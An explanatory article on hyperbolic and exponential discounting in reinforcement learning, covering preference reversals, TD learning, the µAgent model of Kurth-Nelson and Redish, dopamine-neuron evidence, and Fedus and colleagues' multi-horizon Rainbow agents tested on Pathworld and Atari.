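# Hyperbolic discounting and multiple horizons in reinforcement learning agents

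## Discount functions and why learning agents use the exponential one

Under hyperbolic discounting, the value of a delayed reward falls steeply over short delays and gently over long ones. Psychologists use it to describe choices people and animals make. Reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward, usually relies on exponential discounting instead, where each further step of delay reduces a reward's value by the same proportion. Exponential discounting fits the standard learning algorithms so closely that researchers have mostly built hyperbolic agents indirectly, by averaging many exponential learners with different time horizons.

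The agent is a program that acts in a series of time steps. At each step it is in some state, such as a position on a board or the current screen of a video game. It picks an action, receives a number called the reward, and moves to a new state. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. A policy is stationary if the choice depends only on the state, not on how much time has passed.

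The agent aims to maximise a weighted sum of future rewards. The discount function, d(t), is the weight the agent gives now to a reward that arrives t steps later, with d(0) = 1. The Q-value of an action in a given state is the expected weighted sum if the agent takes that action and then follows a given policy.

*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl, 2022) gives three reasons to discount future rewards. First, if a task never ends, a policy that receives a reward of 1 per step and one that receives 2 both have infinite undiscounted totals, so the agent can't rank them. Second, discounting makes an agent favour short routes to a goal, which saves time and energy. Third, a discount can represent the chance that the task ends before the reward arrives.

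### The two formulas

Exponential discounting multiplies a reward by the same number, the discount factor γ, for each step of delay:

d(t) = γ^t, with γ between 0 and 1.

Hyperbolic discounting divides the reward by a quantity that grows with the delay:

d(t) = 1/(1 + kt), where a larger k means more impatience.

Exponential and hyperbolic discounting can give almost identical weights after one step. With γ = 0.9 and k = 0.1, these weights are 0.90 and 0.91, respectively. After ten steps they are 0.35 and 0.50, and after a hundred they are about 0.00003 and 0.09.

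The hyperbolic formula came from research on animal and human choice. According to *The value of initiating a pursuit in temporal decision-making*, the psychologist George Ainslie first conjectured that value was reward divided by delay, which goes to infinity as the delay approaches zero. James Mazur later added the 1, which keeps the value finite, and the k, which lets the curve fit individuals with different levels of patience.

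An exponential agent's discount weights, 1, γ, γ² and so on, add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is also a rule of thumb for how many steps ahead the agent effectively looks. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of γ = 0.99, for which this effective horizon is about 100 steps. About 37% of the total weight (0.99^100) still lies beyond step 100. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines the horizon more strictly, as the smallest number of steps beyond which the remaining share of the weight is no more than a chosen tolerance. At a tolerance of 5%, an agent with γ = 0.99 has a horizon of 299 steps.

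Hyperbolic discounting has no such horizon. With k = 1, its weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and their sum grows without limit. A hyperbolic agent that received a steady reward forever would again have to compare infinite totals. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, note that hyperbolic discounting is the only frequently used scheme with this problem. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, avoid it by considering only tasks that end.

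### A preference reversal in numbers

The two curves also lead to different choices. Fedus and colleagues illustrate this with a stranger who offers $1.0 million today or $1.1 million tomorrow. Many people would take the $1.0 million today. If the choice is instead between $1.0 million in 365 days and $1.1 million in 366, many of the same people would wait the extra day. Lattimore and Hutter cite the same pattern for smaller sums, where people who prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days switch to the $100 once it is available immediately.

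A hyperbolic agent behaves this way too. Setting k = 1 per day makes the agent extremely impatient but keeps the arithmetic easy. If the smaller sum is due in t days, the agent compares 1.0/(1 + t) with 1.1/(2 + t).

| Days until the smaller sum (t) | Present value of $1.0M | Present value of $1.1M | Choice | d(t+1)/d(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.0M | $0.55M | Take the smaller sum | 1/2 |
| 9 | $0.1M | $0.1M | Indifferent | 10/11 |
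| 365 | $0.00273M | $0.00300M | Wait for the larger sum | 366/367 |

The last column, which gives the fraction of value that survives one more day of waiting, explains the switch. An extra 10% of money makes up for the extra day only when that fraction exceeds 10/11. For the hyperbolic agent, the fraction equals 10/11 when the smaller sum is exactly nine days away. An agent that faces the choice a year ahead therefore plans to wait. But it keeps measuring delay from the present moment, so it abandons the plan once the smaller sum is fewer than nine days away, a change known as a preference reversal.

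An exponential agent compares γ^t × 1.0 with γ^(t+1) × 1.1. Dividing both by γ^t leaves 1.0 and 1.1γ, which don't depend on t. If γ is above 10/11 (about 0.909), the agent waits for the larger sum, whether the money is due today or in a year. If γ is below that, it always takes the smaller sum. Its preference therefore never changes merely because time has passed.

An agent with this property is time-consistent, meaning it sticks to the plan it originally judged best unless it learns something unforeseen. Fedus and colleagues report that the economist Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that the exponential function is the only time-consistent "sliding" discount function. A sliding function restarts at every decision, so the agent always discounts from the present.

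Lattimore and Hutter give a proof for discrete time steps. In outline, if an agent is indifferent between a reward due in t steps and a larger one due in t + 1, the ratio of the smaller reward to the larger must equal d(t+1)/d(t). One step later, the delays are t − 1 and t. If d(t)/d(t−1) differs from the earlier ratio, the agent is no longer indifferent, and a slight change to one of the rewards produces a pair on which its preference reverses. A consistent agent therefore needs the same ratio at every delay. If that ratio is γ, then d(1) = γ, d(2) = γ², and so on, which is the exponential formula.

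One way around the theorem is to measure every delay from the start of the episode. An agent that does this keeps to its plan under any discount function, but it has to track elapsed time. An agent that measures delays from the present and discounts them hyperbolically has no single best plan. *Equilibrium policies when preferences are time inconsistent* (2008) describes a plethora of temporarily optimal policies, each best from one date only. The agent can abandon yesterday's policy today unless it found a way yesterday to commit itself.

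### Temporal-difference learning needs a constant ratio

Consistency matters to economists, but engineers have a more immediate reason to prefer the exponential curve, which is that their learning algorithms depend on it. Suppose an agent following some policy will receive rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on. Their discounted sum is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Every term after the first contains at least one γ, so the sum is also

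r₀ + γ(r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …).

The bracket is the discounted sum as the agent will see it one step later. The value of the present situation is therefore the reward now plus γ times the value of the next situation, and the whole infinite future has shrunk to a single step. For Q-values, this relation is the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = E[r + γQ(s′, a′)]

Here s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the policy picks there, and E is the average over any randomness.

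Temporal-difference (TD) learning uses this relation to learn from experience. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) traces the method to Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto in the 1980s. The agent keeps an estimate V(s) of the value of each state. After each step, it uses the reward r and the next state s′ to form a slightly better-informed estimate, r + γV(s′). The TD error is the difference between the two estimates, r + γV(s′) − V(s). The agent then moves V(s) a fraction of the way towards the new estimate.

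The textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* illustrates this with a drive home. A commuter leaving the office expects the trip to take 30 minutes. Five minutes later, at the car, the commuter sees rain and expects another 35 minutes. The new total is 40, so the TD error is +10 minutes. (The "rewards" are minutes elapsed, with no discounting, so γ = 1.) If the learner moves its estimate halfway toward the new total, the estimate for "leaving the office" rises at once from 30 to 35 minutes. A method that waits for the final outcome could not make any correction until the trip was over, and in a task without an end it could never make one.

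The same trick fails for a hyperbolic agent. With k = 1, the agent now gives the rewards r₁, r₂, r₃ the weights 1/2, 1/3, 1/4. One step later, it will give them the weights 1, 1/2, 1/3. To recover the present weights from the later ones, it would have to multiply them by 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4 respectively. No single factor converts all three, because the ratio d(t+1)/d(t) rises with t, from 1/2 at t = 0 to 10/11 at t = 9, and approaches 1.

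For example, suppose a hyperbolic agent could move to a state that pays 1 immediately or to one that pays 2 after a one-step wait. Each state has a value of 1 when the agent is in it, but from one step earlier the first is worth 1/2 and the second 2/3. The value of the present state therefore can't be computed from the value of the next state alone, which is all a TD learner has stored.

*Discounting of reward sequences* (Zarr, Alexander and Brown, 2014) attributes the near-universal use of exponential discounting in reinforcement learning mainly to this convenience. It also describes a partial solution for a single future reward of size R, in which an agent computes the hyperbola one step at a time by dividing the next value V by 1 + kV/R. This works because the amount by which V has already shrunk depends on how far off the reward is. But the agent needs to know R, and the total value of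 several rewards is no longer the sum of their separate values, because each reward raises the effective value of its neighbours.

Exponential discounting also comes with a convergence guarantee. If rewards are bounded and γ is below 1, the Bellman update is a contraction, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. Applying the update to any two sets of value estimates shrinks the largest gap between them to at most γ times its previous size. Repeated updates therefore converge to the same values from any starting point, at least when the agent can compute the averages exactly. The good practical reasons for using the exponential form are thus computational. In *Why wait?*, Tannira and Bettencourt (2026) observe that the field mostly chooses γ for convenience, while evolutionary biologists derive their discount rates from death rates and population growth.

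### Discounting as a response to risk

A discount function can also encode a belief about the world. In 1998 the theorist Peter Sozou worked out that if an agent discounts a future reward only because it might not survive to collect it, it should weight a reward at time t by the probability that it will still be alive at t. The mathematics is the same if the danger is to the reward rather than the agent. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* gives the example of a lender, who should charge interest based on the borrower's risk of default.

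Let the risk per unit of time, the hazard rate, be a known constant λ. Survival then falls by the same proportion in every interval, and the probability of lasting until t is e^(−λt). This is exponential discounting with

γ = e^(−λ).

A discount factor γ of 0.99 is right for an agent with about a 1% chance of dying at each step. An agent that uses a single γ therefore behaves as if it knew exactly how dangerous its environment is, which Fedus and colleagues call a strong assumption.

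Now suppose the hazard is constant but the agent does not know its value. It should work out the survival probability for each possible λ and average them, weighting each by how likely it is. Sozou took an exponential prior with mean k, p(λ) = (1/k)e^(−λ/k), under which low hazards are the most likely and high ones progressively less so. The average is

∫₀^∞ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k) ∫₀^∞ e^(−λ(t + 1/k)) dλ.

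The integral of e^(−λc) from zero to infinity is 1/c. With c = t + 1/k, this gives

(1/k) × 1/(t + 1/k) = 1/(1 + kt),

which is the hyperbola, and its k turns out to be the average hazard.

The curve flattens because high hazard rates soon contribute little to the average chance of survival. With a known hazard of 1 per day, the chance of lasting ten days is e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000. With an uncertain hazard whose mean is also 1 per day, the chance is 1 in 11, and nearly all of that comes from the possibility that the hazard was low all along. If the stranger's promise has held for 365 days, the stranger probably keeps promises, so one more day adds little risk. Likewise, an agent that keeps surviving has reason to lower its estimate of the hazard.

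Other priors over the hazard rate give different discount functions. If every hazard between 0 and k is equally likely, the discount function is (1 − e^(−kt))/(kt). A gamma prior, which is bell-like or decaying depending on its shape parameter n, gives a family of functions that Tannira and Bettencourt write as (1 + mt/n)^(−n), where m is the mean hazard. The function is the plain hyperbola when n = 1 and approaches the exponential as n grows.

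Sozou's argument shows that a hyperbolic discounter need not be irrational. It is much weaker at explaining why real animals are impatient, because Tannira and Bettencourt estimate that mortality alone would justify discount rates one to two orders of magnitude below those observed. Researchers also dispute how well the hyperbola fits actual choices. In *Association of temporal discounting with transdiagnostic symptom dimensions*, which fitted rival curves to 54 choices per participant, the hyperbola predicted people's decisions only slightly better than the exponential did. Preference reversals are common, but *In Search of the Preference Reversal Zone* notes that earlier studies found no support for the models' predictions of when they occur, though those studies had overlooked the effect of reward size on discounting.

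## Kurth-Nelson and Redish: hyperbolic discounting from many exponential learners

Sozou obtained the hyperbola by averaging over an agent's uncertainty about the hazard rate. The same arithmetic works for an average over learners. In *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*, Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009) built a simulated agent from many exponential learners, each with its own discount factor, and found that the agent as a whole discounted hyperbolically. As neuroscientists, they wanted a model that used TD learning but made choices the way animals do.

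### How the µAgents learn and vote

Kurth-Nelson and Redish call the small learners µAgents, or micro-agents. The simulation gives each µAgent a random γ, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. Each µAgent keeps its own table of state values and computes its own TD error. (It also keeps its own guess about which state the world is in. That feature explains other findings about dopamine, and the discounting result doesn't depend on it.)

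A state in this model can last for several time steps. If a µAgent leaves state s after d steps, receives reward r and enters state s′, its error is

δ = γ^d (r + V(s′)) − V(s).

This is the usual TD error, except that the µAgent discounts for the whole wait at once.

An animal can only press one lever at a time, so the agent combines the µAgents' value estimates into a single choice. It adds up the estimates for each available action, then picks each action with a probability proportional to its total. Early in training it mostly explores at random, and it explores 5% less after each reward.

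The agent adds up its µAgents' values rather than counting how many µAgents prefer each option, and this changes its choices. Take the stranger's offer of $1.0 million, or $1.1 million a day later. A µAgent prefers to wait if its γ is above 10/11, however far off the money is, so about one µAgent in eleven would always prefer to wait and the count would never change. In the sum, however, impatient µAgents lose influence as the money moves further away. With ten days to go, a µAgent with γ = 0.5 values $1 million at less than $1,000, while one with γ = 0.95 still values it at about $600,000. Patient µAgents therefore dominate decisions about distant rewards, and the agent shows preference reversals that none of its µAgents would show alone.

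A reward of 1 that is t steps away is worth γ^t to a single µAgent. The average over all values of γ is

∫₀¹ γ^t dγ = 1/(1 + t),

which is the hyperbola with k = 1. It is also Sozou's result in another form, because if the hazard λ has an exponential prior with mean 1, then e^(−λ) is uniform between 0 and 1. To get a different k, the agent needs values of γ with density (1/k)γ^(1/k − 1). This favours patient µAgents when k is below 1 and impatient ones when k is above 1.

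### Measuring the agent's discount curve

Kurth-Nelson and Redish tested the simulated agent with a version of the adjusting-delay procedure that Mazur used with pigeons. The agent chooses between two levers, one giving reward R₁ after delay D₁ and the other giving R₂ after D₂. The experimenter fixes both rewards and D₁, then adjusts D₂ until the agent picks the two levers equally often over 300 trials. Repeating this for several values of D₁ gives a line of indifference points.

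The slope of the line depends on the discount function. For a hyperbolic agent, indifference means R₁/(1 + kD₁) = R₂/(1 + kD₂), which rearranges to

D₂ = (R₂/R₁)D₁ + (R₂/R₁ − 1)/k.

If the second reward is twice as large, each extra second of delay on the first lever offsets two on the second for a hyperbolic agent. For an exponential agent, the slope is always 1, whatever the reward sizes. The simulated agent produced lines with a slope of R₂/R₁ and roughly the intercept that the hyperbola predicts.

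Kurth-Nelson and Redish also fitted a hyperbola to the discounting of an agent with 200 µAgents and got an R² of 0.9999 (1 is a perfect fit). This confirms that the voting works as intended, though the integral already guaranteed a close fit. With fewer µAgents, the curve drops too fast at long delays, because eventually only the most patient µAgent contributes noticeably. Ten µAgents with γ evenly spaced from 0.05 to 0.95 give a reward 100 steps away a value of about 0.0006, while the hyperbola gives 0.0099. With 200 evenly spaced µAgents, the error at that delay is only about 1%.

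The agent discounted more slowly when more of its µAgents had a high γ, and faster when more had a low γ. Kurth-Nelson and Redish suggest that a mix skewed toward low γ could explain why smokers, problem gamblers and drug users discount faster than other people. Some mixes, such as one with many µAgents at very high and very low γ and few in between, don't produce a hyperbola.

### Splitting one wait into ten

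In the most instructive simulation, Kurth-Nelson and Redish tested whether the way an agent divides up time changes how much it discounts a reward. If a reward is ten steps away, the agent could represent the wait as one ten-step state or as a chain of ten one-step states. The delay is the same, so the discount should be too. They compared four kinds of learner. The table shows the value each one should give a reward of 1, with k = 1.

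| Learner | One ten-step state | Ten one-step states |
|---|---|---|
| One hyperbolic learner | 1/11 | 1/1024 |
| One exponential learner | γ^10 | γ^10 |
| Many µAgents, one shared value table | 1/11 | 1/1024 |
| Many µAgents, separate value tables | 1/11 | 1/11 |

The single hyperbolic learner applies 1/(1 + d) each time it changes state. For one ten-step wait, this gives the correct hyperbolic value, 1/11. In the chain, every wait lasts one step, so the learner halves the value ten times and ends up with (1/2)^10, which is exponential discounting with γ = 1/2.

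The single exponential learner passes the test because multiplying by γ ten times is the same as multiplying by γ^10 once, but its discounting isn't hyperbolic in either case.

µAgents that share one value table fail in the same way as the single hyperbolic learner. Each µAgent pulls the shared value of a state towards its own γ times the value of the next state, so the shared value settles at the average γ, which is 1/2, times the next value. At the following link in the chain, the µAgents start from this average and halve it again. After two steps they have squared the average of γ, which gives 1/4. The hyperbola requires the average of γ², which is 1/3.

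With separate tables, each µAgent compounds its own γ along the chain, and the agent averages their estimates only when it chooses. Ten steps back, the tables hold γ^10 for every γ, and the average is 1/11. To discount hyperbolically, an agent must therefore have a spread of discount factors and also keep the µAgents' estimates separate until it chooses.

It was an open question in 2009 whether people and animals pass the same test. Kurth-Nelson and Redish proposed linking several delays in a row to see whether subjects discount the chain faster than a single delay of the same total length.

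### Giving up temptation in advance

An agent whose preferences reverse can protect itself through precommitment, which means removing the tempting option early, as a person does by putting savings into an account with withdrawal penalties. In *Don’t Let Me Do That!*, Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2012) review their own comparison of four TD models meant to discount hyperbolically. Only the µAgent model precommitted. The other three discounted hyperbolically only across a single change of state or in settings without choices.

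An example with two µAgents, one with γ = 0.9 and one with γ = 0.1, shows why. The agent will face a choice between $100 immediately and $150 a day later. Six days before that choice, it can move to a situation where only the $150 is available.

At the moment of choice, the patient µAgent values the two options at $100 and $135, and the impatient µAgent values them at $100 and $15. The averages are $100 and $75, so the agent favours the first option. Six days earlier, the patient µAgent values the options at about $53 and $72, while the impatient µAgent values both at less than a cent. The averages are about $27 and $36, so the agent favours the second option.

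A learner that stored only the averages, 100 and 75, would have to shrink both by the same factor to work out their value six days earlier. The $100 would still have the higher value, so the learner would never precommit. Precommitment therefore needs µAgents with different discount factors and separate value tables, as the state-chain test does. Any discount curve that produces the right preference reversal is enough, even if it isn't an exact hyperbola.

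The agent also doesn't need to foresee its own weakness. Each µAgent learns that entering the tempting situation usually leads to the agent taking the $100. The agent comes to prefer the $150 situation from a distance through ordinary trial and error. Kurth-Nelson and Redish also describe a possibility in which a slow, deliberate decision system plans around a more impulsive one. That version could involve real insight into future temptation.

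The model predicts that the most impulsive agents will have the strongest preference for precommitment, provided that enough time separates the commitment from the temptation. Precommitment also depends heavily on the tail of the discount curve. For two people whose choices fitted almost the same hyperbola, the model predicted that one would favour precommitment and the other would avoid it. These unexpected predictions were hard to check in 2012 because researchers had no established laboratory method for getting people to precommit.

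### Do brains contain µAgents?

Hyperbolic choices alone can't confirm the model, because other mechanisms also produce them. An animal might be maximising its average reward per unit of time while ignoring the gaps between trials, or it might misjudge long delays. Kurth-Nelson and Redish therefore looked for signs of separate discount factors in the brain. They cited brain scans in which Tanaka and colleagues found a gradient of discount factors across the human striatum, a region that receives much of the brain's dopamine. Tryptophan, which the body uses to make serotonin, changed people's discount rates and which parts of the striatum were active. In *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* (2024), Mohebi, Wei and colleagues later called the existing evidence for such a gradient sparse and inconsistent. They measured dopamine release in rats and found the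 shortest horizons in the dorsolateral striatum and the longest in the ventral striatum.

Dopamine neurons are the natural place to look for µAgents because many of them appear to signal TD errors. Dudhabhate and Costa report that in macaque recordings from the 1990s, 55 to 80% of the neurons fired more at unexpected rewards, less when an expected reward did not come, and no differently when a reward arrived as predicted. If each neuron belonged to a µAgent, different neurons should discount at different rates.

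Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, found such differences in mice. In their first task, the mouse smelled one of four odours, each followed by water after a different delay (0.6, 1.5, 3.75 or 9.375 seconds). The team recorded 78 dopamine neurons in eight mice and analysed the 50 that met its criteria. Some neurons responded strongly only to the odour for the shortest delay, while the responses of others declined gradually as the delay grew. The estimated discount factors averaged 0.56 per second, with a standard deviation of 0.21. Neurons within one standard deviation of the average have time constants (the delay after which value falls to 37%) of roughly 1 to 4 seconds.

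Exponential curves fitted the individual neurons' responses better than hyperbolic curves did, as the µAgent model predicts. An earlier study by Kobayashi and Schultz had found the opposite. Masset and colleagues attribute that result to the earlier study's use of unannounced rewards for the zero-delay condition, since surprise alone can produce a large response.

In the second task, mice moved along a virtual-reality track and received a reward 7.35 seconds after the scene began to move. The team analysed 90 neurons from 13 mice, and the neurons' discount factors averaged 0.42 per second with a standard deviation of 0.23. For the 43 neurons recorded in both tasks, the discount factors estimated from each task correlated at 0.45. A neuron's discount factor therefore seems to depend partly on the neuron itself and not just on the task.

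Sousa, Bujalski and colleagues (2025), in *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons*, also reported that dopamine neurons differ in how they discount. Their data include 43 identified neurons from six mice and delays of up to 6 seconds. Sousa (2024) describes the underlying theory, in which the neurons jointly encode how large future rewards may be and when they may come. Five neurons had estimated discount factors above 1, which would mean that delay made a reward more valuable. The team suggests it may have tested too few delays, since it recorded three of the five without an immediate-reward condition. When it used responses to the least predictable rewards as a stand-in for immediate ones, the estimates no longer differed significantly from 1. Removing the longest delay lowered discount factors on average (p = 0.04), but removing the shortest had no clear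 effect.

### Forgetting as a rival explanation

In *Striatal Gradient in Value-Decay Explains Regional Differences in Dopamine Patterns*, Kato and Morita (2025) offer a different account, in which learned values fade. In their basic simulation, an agent passes through five states on the way to a reward, and all its stored values shrink by 1 or 2% at every step. In most runs γ is 1, so the agent doesn't discount.

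Fading keeps the agent from fully predicting the reward. With a learning rate of 0.15 and 1% decay per step, the prediction just before the reward settles at about 74% of the reward's size, because each trial's learning only replaces what the agent has forgotten since the last one. The shortfall carries back through the chain, so earlier states have even lower values. A cue long before the reward therefore produces a smaller dopamine response than one just before it, the same pattern that Masset and colleagues used to estimate discount factors. Kato and Morita urge caution in estimating discount factors from dopamine for this reason, citing both Masset's and Mohebi's work.

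In their account, values fade faster in the medial striatum than in the lateral striatum, which would explain why dopamine signals differ between regions. The evidence so far comes from simulations, and Kato and Morita found no direct demonstration that the relevant connections between neurons decay. Masset and colleagues also found no relation between a neuron's discount factor and how far to the side it lay, though they sampled few lateral positions. Fading and discounting make different predictions. In the basic simulation, fading makes the dopamine signal ramp up towards the reward, while discounting only weakens the response to the cue. If values fade, neurons with ramping signals should also lose their response to a learned cue sooner, for instance by the next day.

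Even if the discount factors are real, these recordings do not show that the brain averages them to make choices. Neither of Masset's tasks offered a choice between a sooner and a later reward. The odour determined the delay in one, and the virtual track moved at a speed the mouse did not control in the other. The team measured how steeply each mouse discounted by its licking before the reward, but this measure did not correlate with the discounting of the neurons.

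The recordings also don't establish whether each neuron has its own value function, a separation that the state-chain test showed to be essential. Masset and colleagues could explain the virtual-reality data about equally well with one value function shared by all the neurons or with a separate one for each.

The brain might also use its different horizons to work out when a reward will arrive. Masset and colleagues could decode the delay from the neurons' combined responses. A single discount factor would not allow this, because a small reward soon and a large one later can have the same value. Masset told Harvard's Department of Molecular and Cellular Biology that the next step is to find out how the brain uses this machinery in real decisions. The µAgent model predicts that shifting the balance of activity towards neurons with short horizons would make an animal choose more impatiently.

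## Fedus and colleagues: a deep agent that learns over many horizons

Kurth-Nelson and Redish's µAgents stored their values in tables with one entry per state, but a video game has far too many possible screens for that. Fedus and colleagues replaced the tables with a single neural network that learns Q-values for several discount factors at once. They also showed how to combine these into Q-values for hyperbolic discounting and many other discount functions.

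### The weighting lemma

Suppose a discount function is a weighted mixture of exponentials:

d(t) = ∫₀¹ w(γ) γ^t dγ

The lemma states that the Q-values under d are then the same mixture of exponential Q-values:

Q_d(s, a) = ∫₀¹ w(γ) Q_γ(s, a) dγ

Both sides must refer to the same fixed policy, so that the expected reward at each future step does not depend on the discount function. Q_d is the sum of these expected rewards weighted by d(t). If the sums are finite, we can replace d(t) with the integral and swap the order of the sum and the integral. Each inner sum is then an ordinary exponential Q-value.

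For the hyperbola, the weights are w(γ) = (1/k)γ^(1/k − 1), which is also the density of discount factors required across µAgents for a given k. But Fedus and colleagues choose the discount factors first and then weight them, instead of varying how many learners have each γ. Other weights give other discount functions. If an agent considers every hazard between 0 and k equally likely, w(γ) = 1/(kγ) for γ between e^(−k) and 1, and zero elsewhere.

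Fedus and colleagues also extended Sozou's argument about hazard from single rewards to whole decision problems. If each episode has a hidden hazard rate, drawn at the start from an exponential prior, then any policy's expected undiscounted reward equals its hyperbolically discounted reward in the same environment without the hazard. An agent can therefore train without the hazard, using a hyperbolic discount to account for the danger it will face later.

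### One network, several heads

The network turns the current state into a set of features. Several heads, which are small output layers, use these features to predict Q-values, each for one discount factor. An extra head adds little computation because most of it goes into the shared features. Each head still compounds its own γ from state to state, as the µAgents with separate tables did.

A finite sum has to replace the integral. Fedus and colleagues approximate the area under the curve with rectangles, one per head. The weights above make this difficult when k is small. With k = 0.01, w(γ) is about 0.003 at γ = 0.9, 37 at γ = 0.99 and 100 at γ = 1, so a few rectangles miss much of the peak. An equivalent formula avoids the problem:

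∫₀¹ g^(kt) dg = 1/(1 + kt)

Here every g between 0 and 1 has equal weight, and the head for g learns with the discount factor g^k. In early tests, Fedus and colleagues found larger errors with the peaked version.

### Which policy does each head learn about?

The lemma applies only if all the heads evaluate the same policy, and ordinary Q-learning doesn't guarantee this. A Q-learning head updates its estimate using the reward plus γ times the value of the best action in the next state, and the action with the highest value can differ between heads with different discount factors. Fedus and colleagues say their heads use standard Q-learning but don't specify whether each one uses its own best action.

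If each head uses its own best action, the weighted sum can be higher than any real policy could achieve. Suppose two equally weighted heads, with γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.1, face the earlier choice between $100 immediately and $150 a day later. The best action at γ = 0.9 is to wait, which is worth $135, while the best action at γ = 0.1 is to take the $100. These two values average $117.50, but the agent can only choose one action for both heads. Taking the $100 averages $100, and waiting averages $75.

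The agent would also lose its reason to precommit. Six days before the choice, the patient head would value both the tempting situation and the one with only the $150 option at about $72, since its own best action in the tempting situation is to wait. A µAgent learns from what the whole agent does, so the patient µAgent values the tempting situation at only $53 and favours avoiding it. For the lemma to hold in tasks with several decisions, every head would have to learn about the action the combined agent will actually take.

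### Pathworld: one decision under an unknown hazard

Fedus and colleagues expect hyperbolic discounting to help only when the hazard is uncertain and the agent faces a real trade-off between small early rewards and large late ones. If the hazard is known and constant, a single γ suffices. They built a small test environment, Pathworld, that meets both conditions.

The agent chooses one of several paths and follows it to the end. Path i takes i² steps and gives a reward of i, so paths with larger rewards are disproportionately long. During training, the agent faces no risk of dying and discounts hyperbolically. At test time, each episode has a hidden hazard rate drawn from an exponential prior with mean k = 0.05, so the agent may die before it reaches the reward.

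The true expected reward of path i is i/(1 + 0.05i²). An exponential agent with γ = 0.975 values it at i × 0.975^(i²).

| Path | Steps | True value | Value with γ = 0.975 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 16 | 2.22 | 2.67 |
| 5 | 25 | 2.22 | 2.66 |
| 10 | 100 | 1.67 | 0.80 |
| 15 | 225 | 1.22 | 0.05 |

The exponential agent picks path 4, which ties with path 5 for best, but its estimates for the long paths are far too low. If only paths 1 and 10 were open, it would take path 1 and give up more than 40% of the expected reward.

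The hyperbolic agent's estimates had a mean squared error of 0.002, while the errors for five single values of γ ranged from 0.566 to 2.809. The formulas above give 0.566 for γ = 0.975 over 15 paths, so that value of γ had the lowest error of the five.

Fedus and colleagues then gave the hyperbolic agent the wrong k. Its error rose to 0.493 when k was twice the true value, 0.814 when it was half, and 1.281 when it was four times the true value. They conclude that a hyperbolic agent with the wrong k is generally more accurate than an exponential one. That holds for most of the exponential agents, but the one with γ = 0.975 had a lower error than two of the three hyperbolic agents with the wrong k.

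In another test, every hazard between 0 and 0.1 was equally likely, so the mean hazard stayed the same but a hyperbola was no longer the correct discount function. The hyperbolic agent's error was 0.235, only slightly lower than the 0.266 for a well-chosen γ of 0.975. The error was 0.470 for γ = 0.95 and 4.029 for γ = 0.99.

Pathworld is a good check of the arithmetic, but it leaves out much of what makes hyperbolic discounting difficult. The agent decides only once, so it never has a chance to change its plan, and the heads have no later actions to rank differently.

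### Atari: the benefit came from learning, not acting

Fedus and colleagues ran a harder test on the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of Atari 2600 games. They added the extra heads to Rainbow, a strong agent that combines several improvements to deep Q-learning. The resulting agent, Hyper-Rainbow, chose actions using its hyperbolic Q-values. It outscored Rainbow on 14 of 19 randomly selected games, with three training runs per game.

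Unlike Rainbow, Hyper-Rainbow learns over several horizons and uses all of them to choose its actions. To separate the effects of these two changes, Fedus and colleagues built Multi-Rainbow, which learns over the same horizons but acts on the Q-values for a single γ. It did about as well as Hyper-Rainbow, so most of the improvement over Rainbow seems to come from learning the extra Q-values rather than from acting on a hyperbolic discount.

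Learning the extra Q-values is an auxiliary task, a prediction the network is trained on to improve its shared features. Rewards in a game may be rare, and predicting them over several horizons gives the network more to learn from.

In the scores Fedus and colleagues list for all 60 games, Multi-Rainbow did better than Rainbow on 39, worse on 18 and the same on 3. If the auxiliary task made no difference and the games were independent, a split this uneven would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. The effect varied widely between games. On Seaquest the score rose from 11,792 to 64,985, while on Private Eye it fell from 21,591 to 889. With only three runs per game, it is hard to know how much of either change was luck.

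The auxiliary task also improved performance on 9 of 10 games for C51, an agent that predicts a whole distribution of future rewards instead of an average. But the multi-horizon C51 agent combined poorly with prioritized replay, a technique in which the agent practises more often on past experiences that produced large TD errors. Adding prioritized replay hurt performance on 4 of the 10 games.

A possible reason is that the agent averaged the TD errors from all its heads, including heads it never used to act, to choose which past experiences to replay. Using only the error from the head with the largest γ gave better early results, but those runs were only about half finished.

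### A cap on γ removes the long tail

There are two possible explanations for the tie between Hyper-Rainbow and Multi-Rainbow. First, hyperbolic discounting may not help in Atari games, because they lack the hidden, varying hazard of Pathworld. Their main source of randomness in these experiments was that the game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action. Second, Hyper-Rainbow probably did not discount hyperbolically over long delays.

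Learning can become unstable when γ is very close to 1, so Fedus and colleagues set a maximum, γ_max. Stopping the integral there gives

∫₀^γ_max (1/k) γ^(1/k − 1) γ^t dγ = γ_max^(1/k) × γ_max^t/(1 + kt).

The first factor is the same at every delay, so it doesn't affect choices. The rest is the hyperbola multiplied by an exponential, and the exponential dominates at long delays.

The listed Atari settings are ten heads, γ_max = 0.99 and k = 0.01. The caption mentions only the Multi agents, but several parameter names begin with "HyperRainbowAgent", so the hyperbolic agent probably used the same values. If so, the weights relative to an immediate reward are as follows.

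| Delay in steps | True hyperbola | Hyperbola cut at γ_max | Exponential, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.822 | 0.904 |
| 100 | 0.500 | 0.183 | 0.366 |
| 500 | 0.167 | 0.001 | 0.007 |

At 500 steps, the true hyperbola weights a reward about 150 times as heavily as the cut version does. The cut version discounts delayed rewards even more steeply than the plain exponential agent with γ = 0.99. Different weights for the heads could not fix this, because a positively weighted mixture of discount factors no larger than 0.99 can never fall more slowly than 0.99^t.

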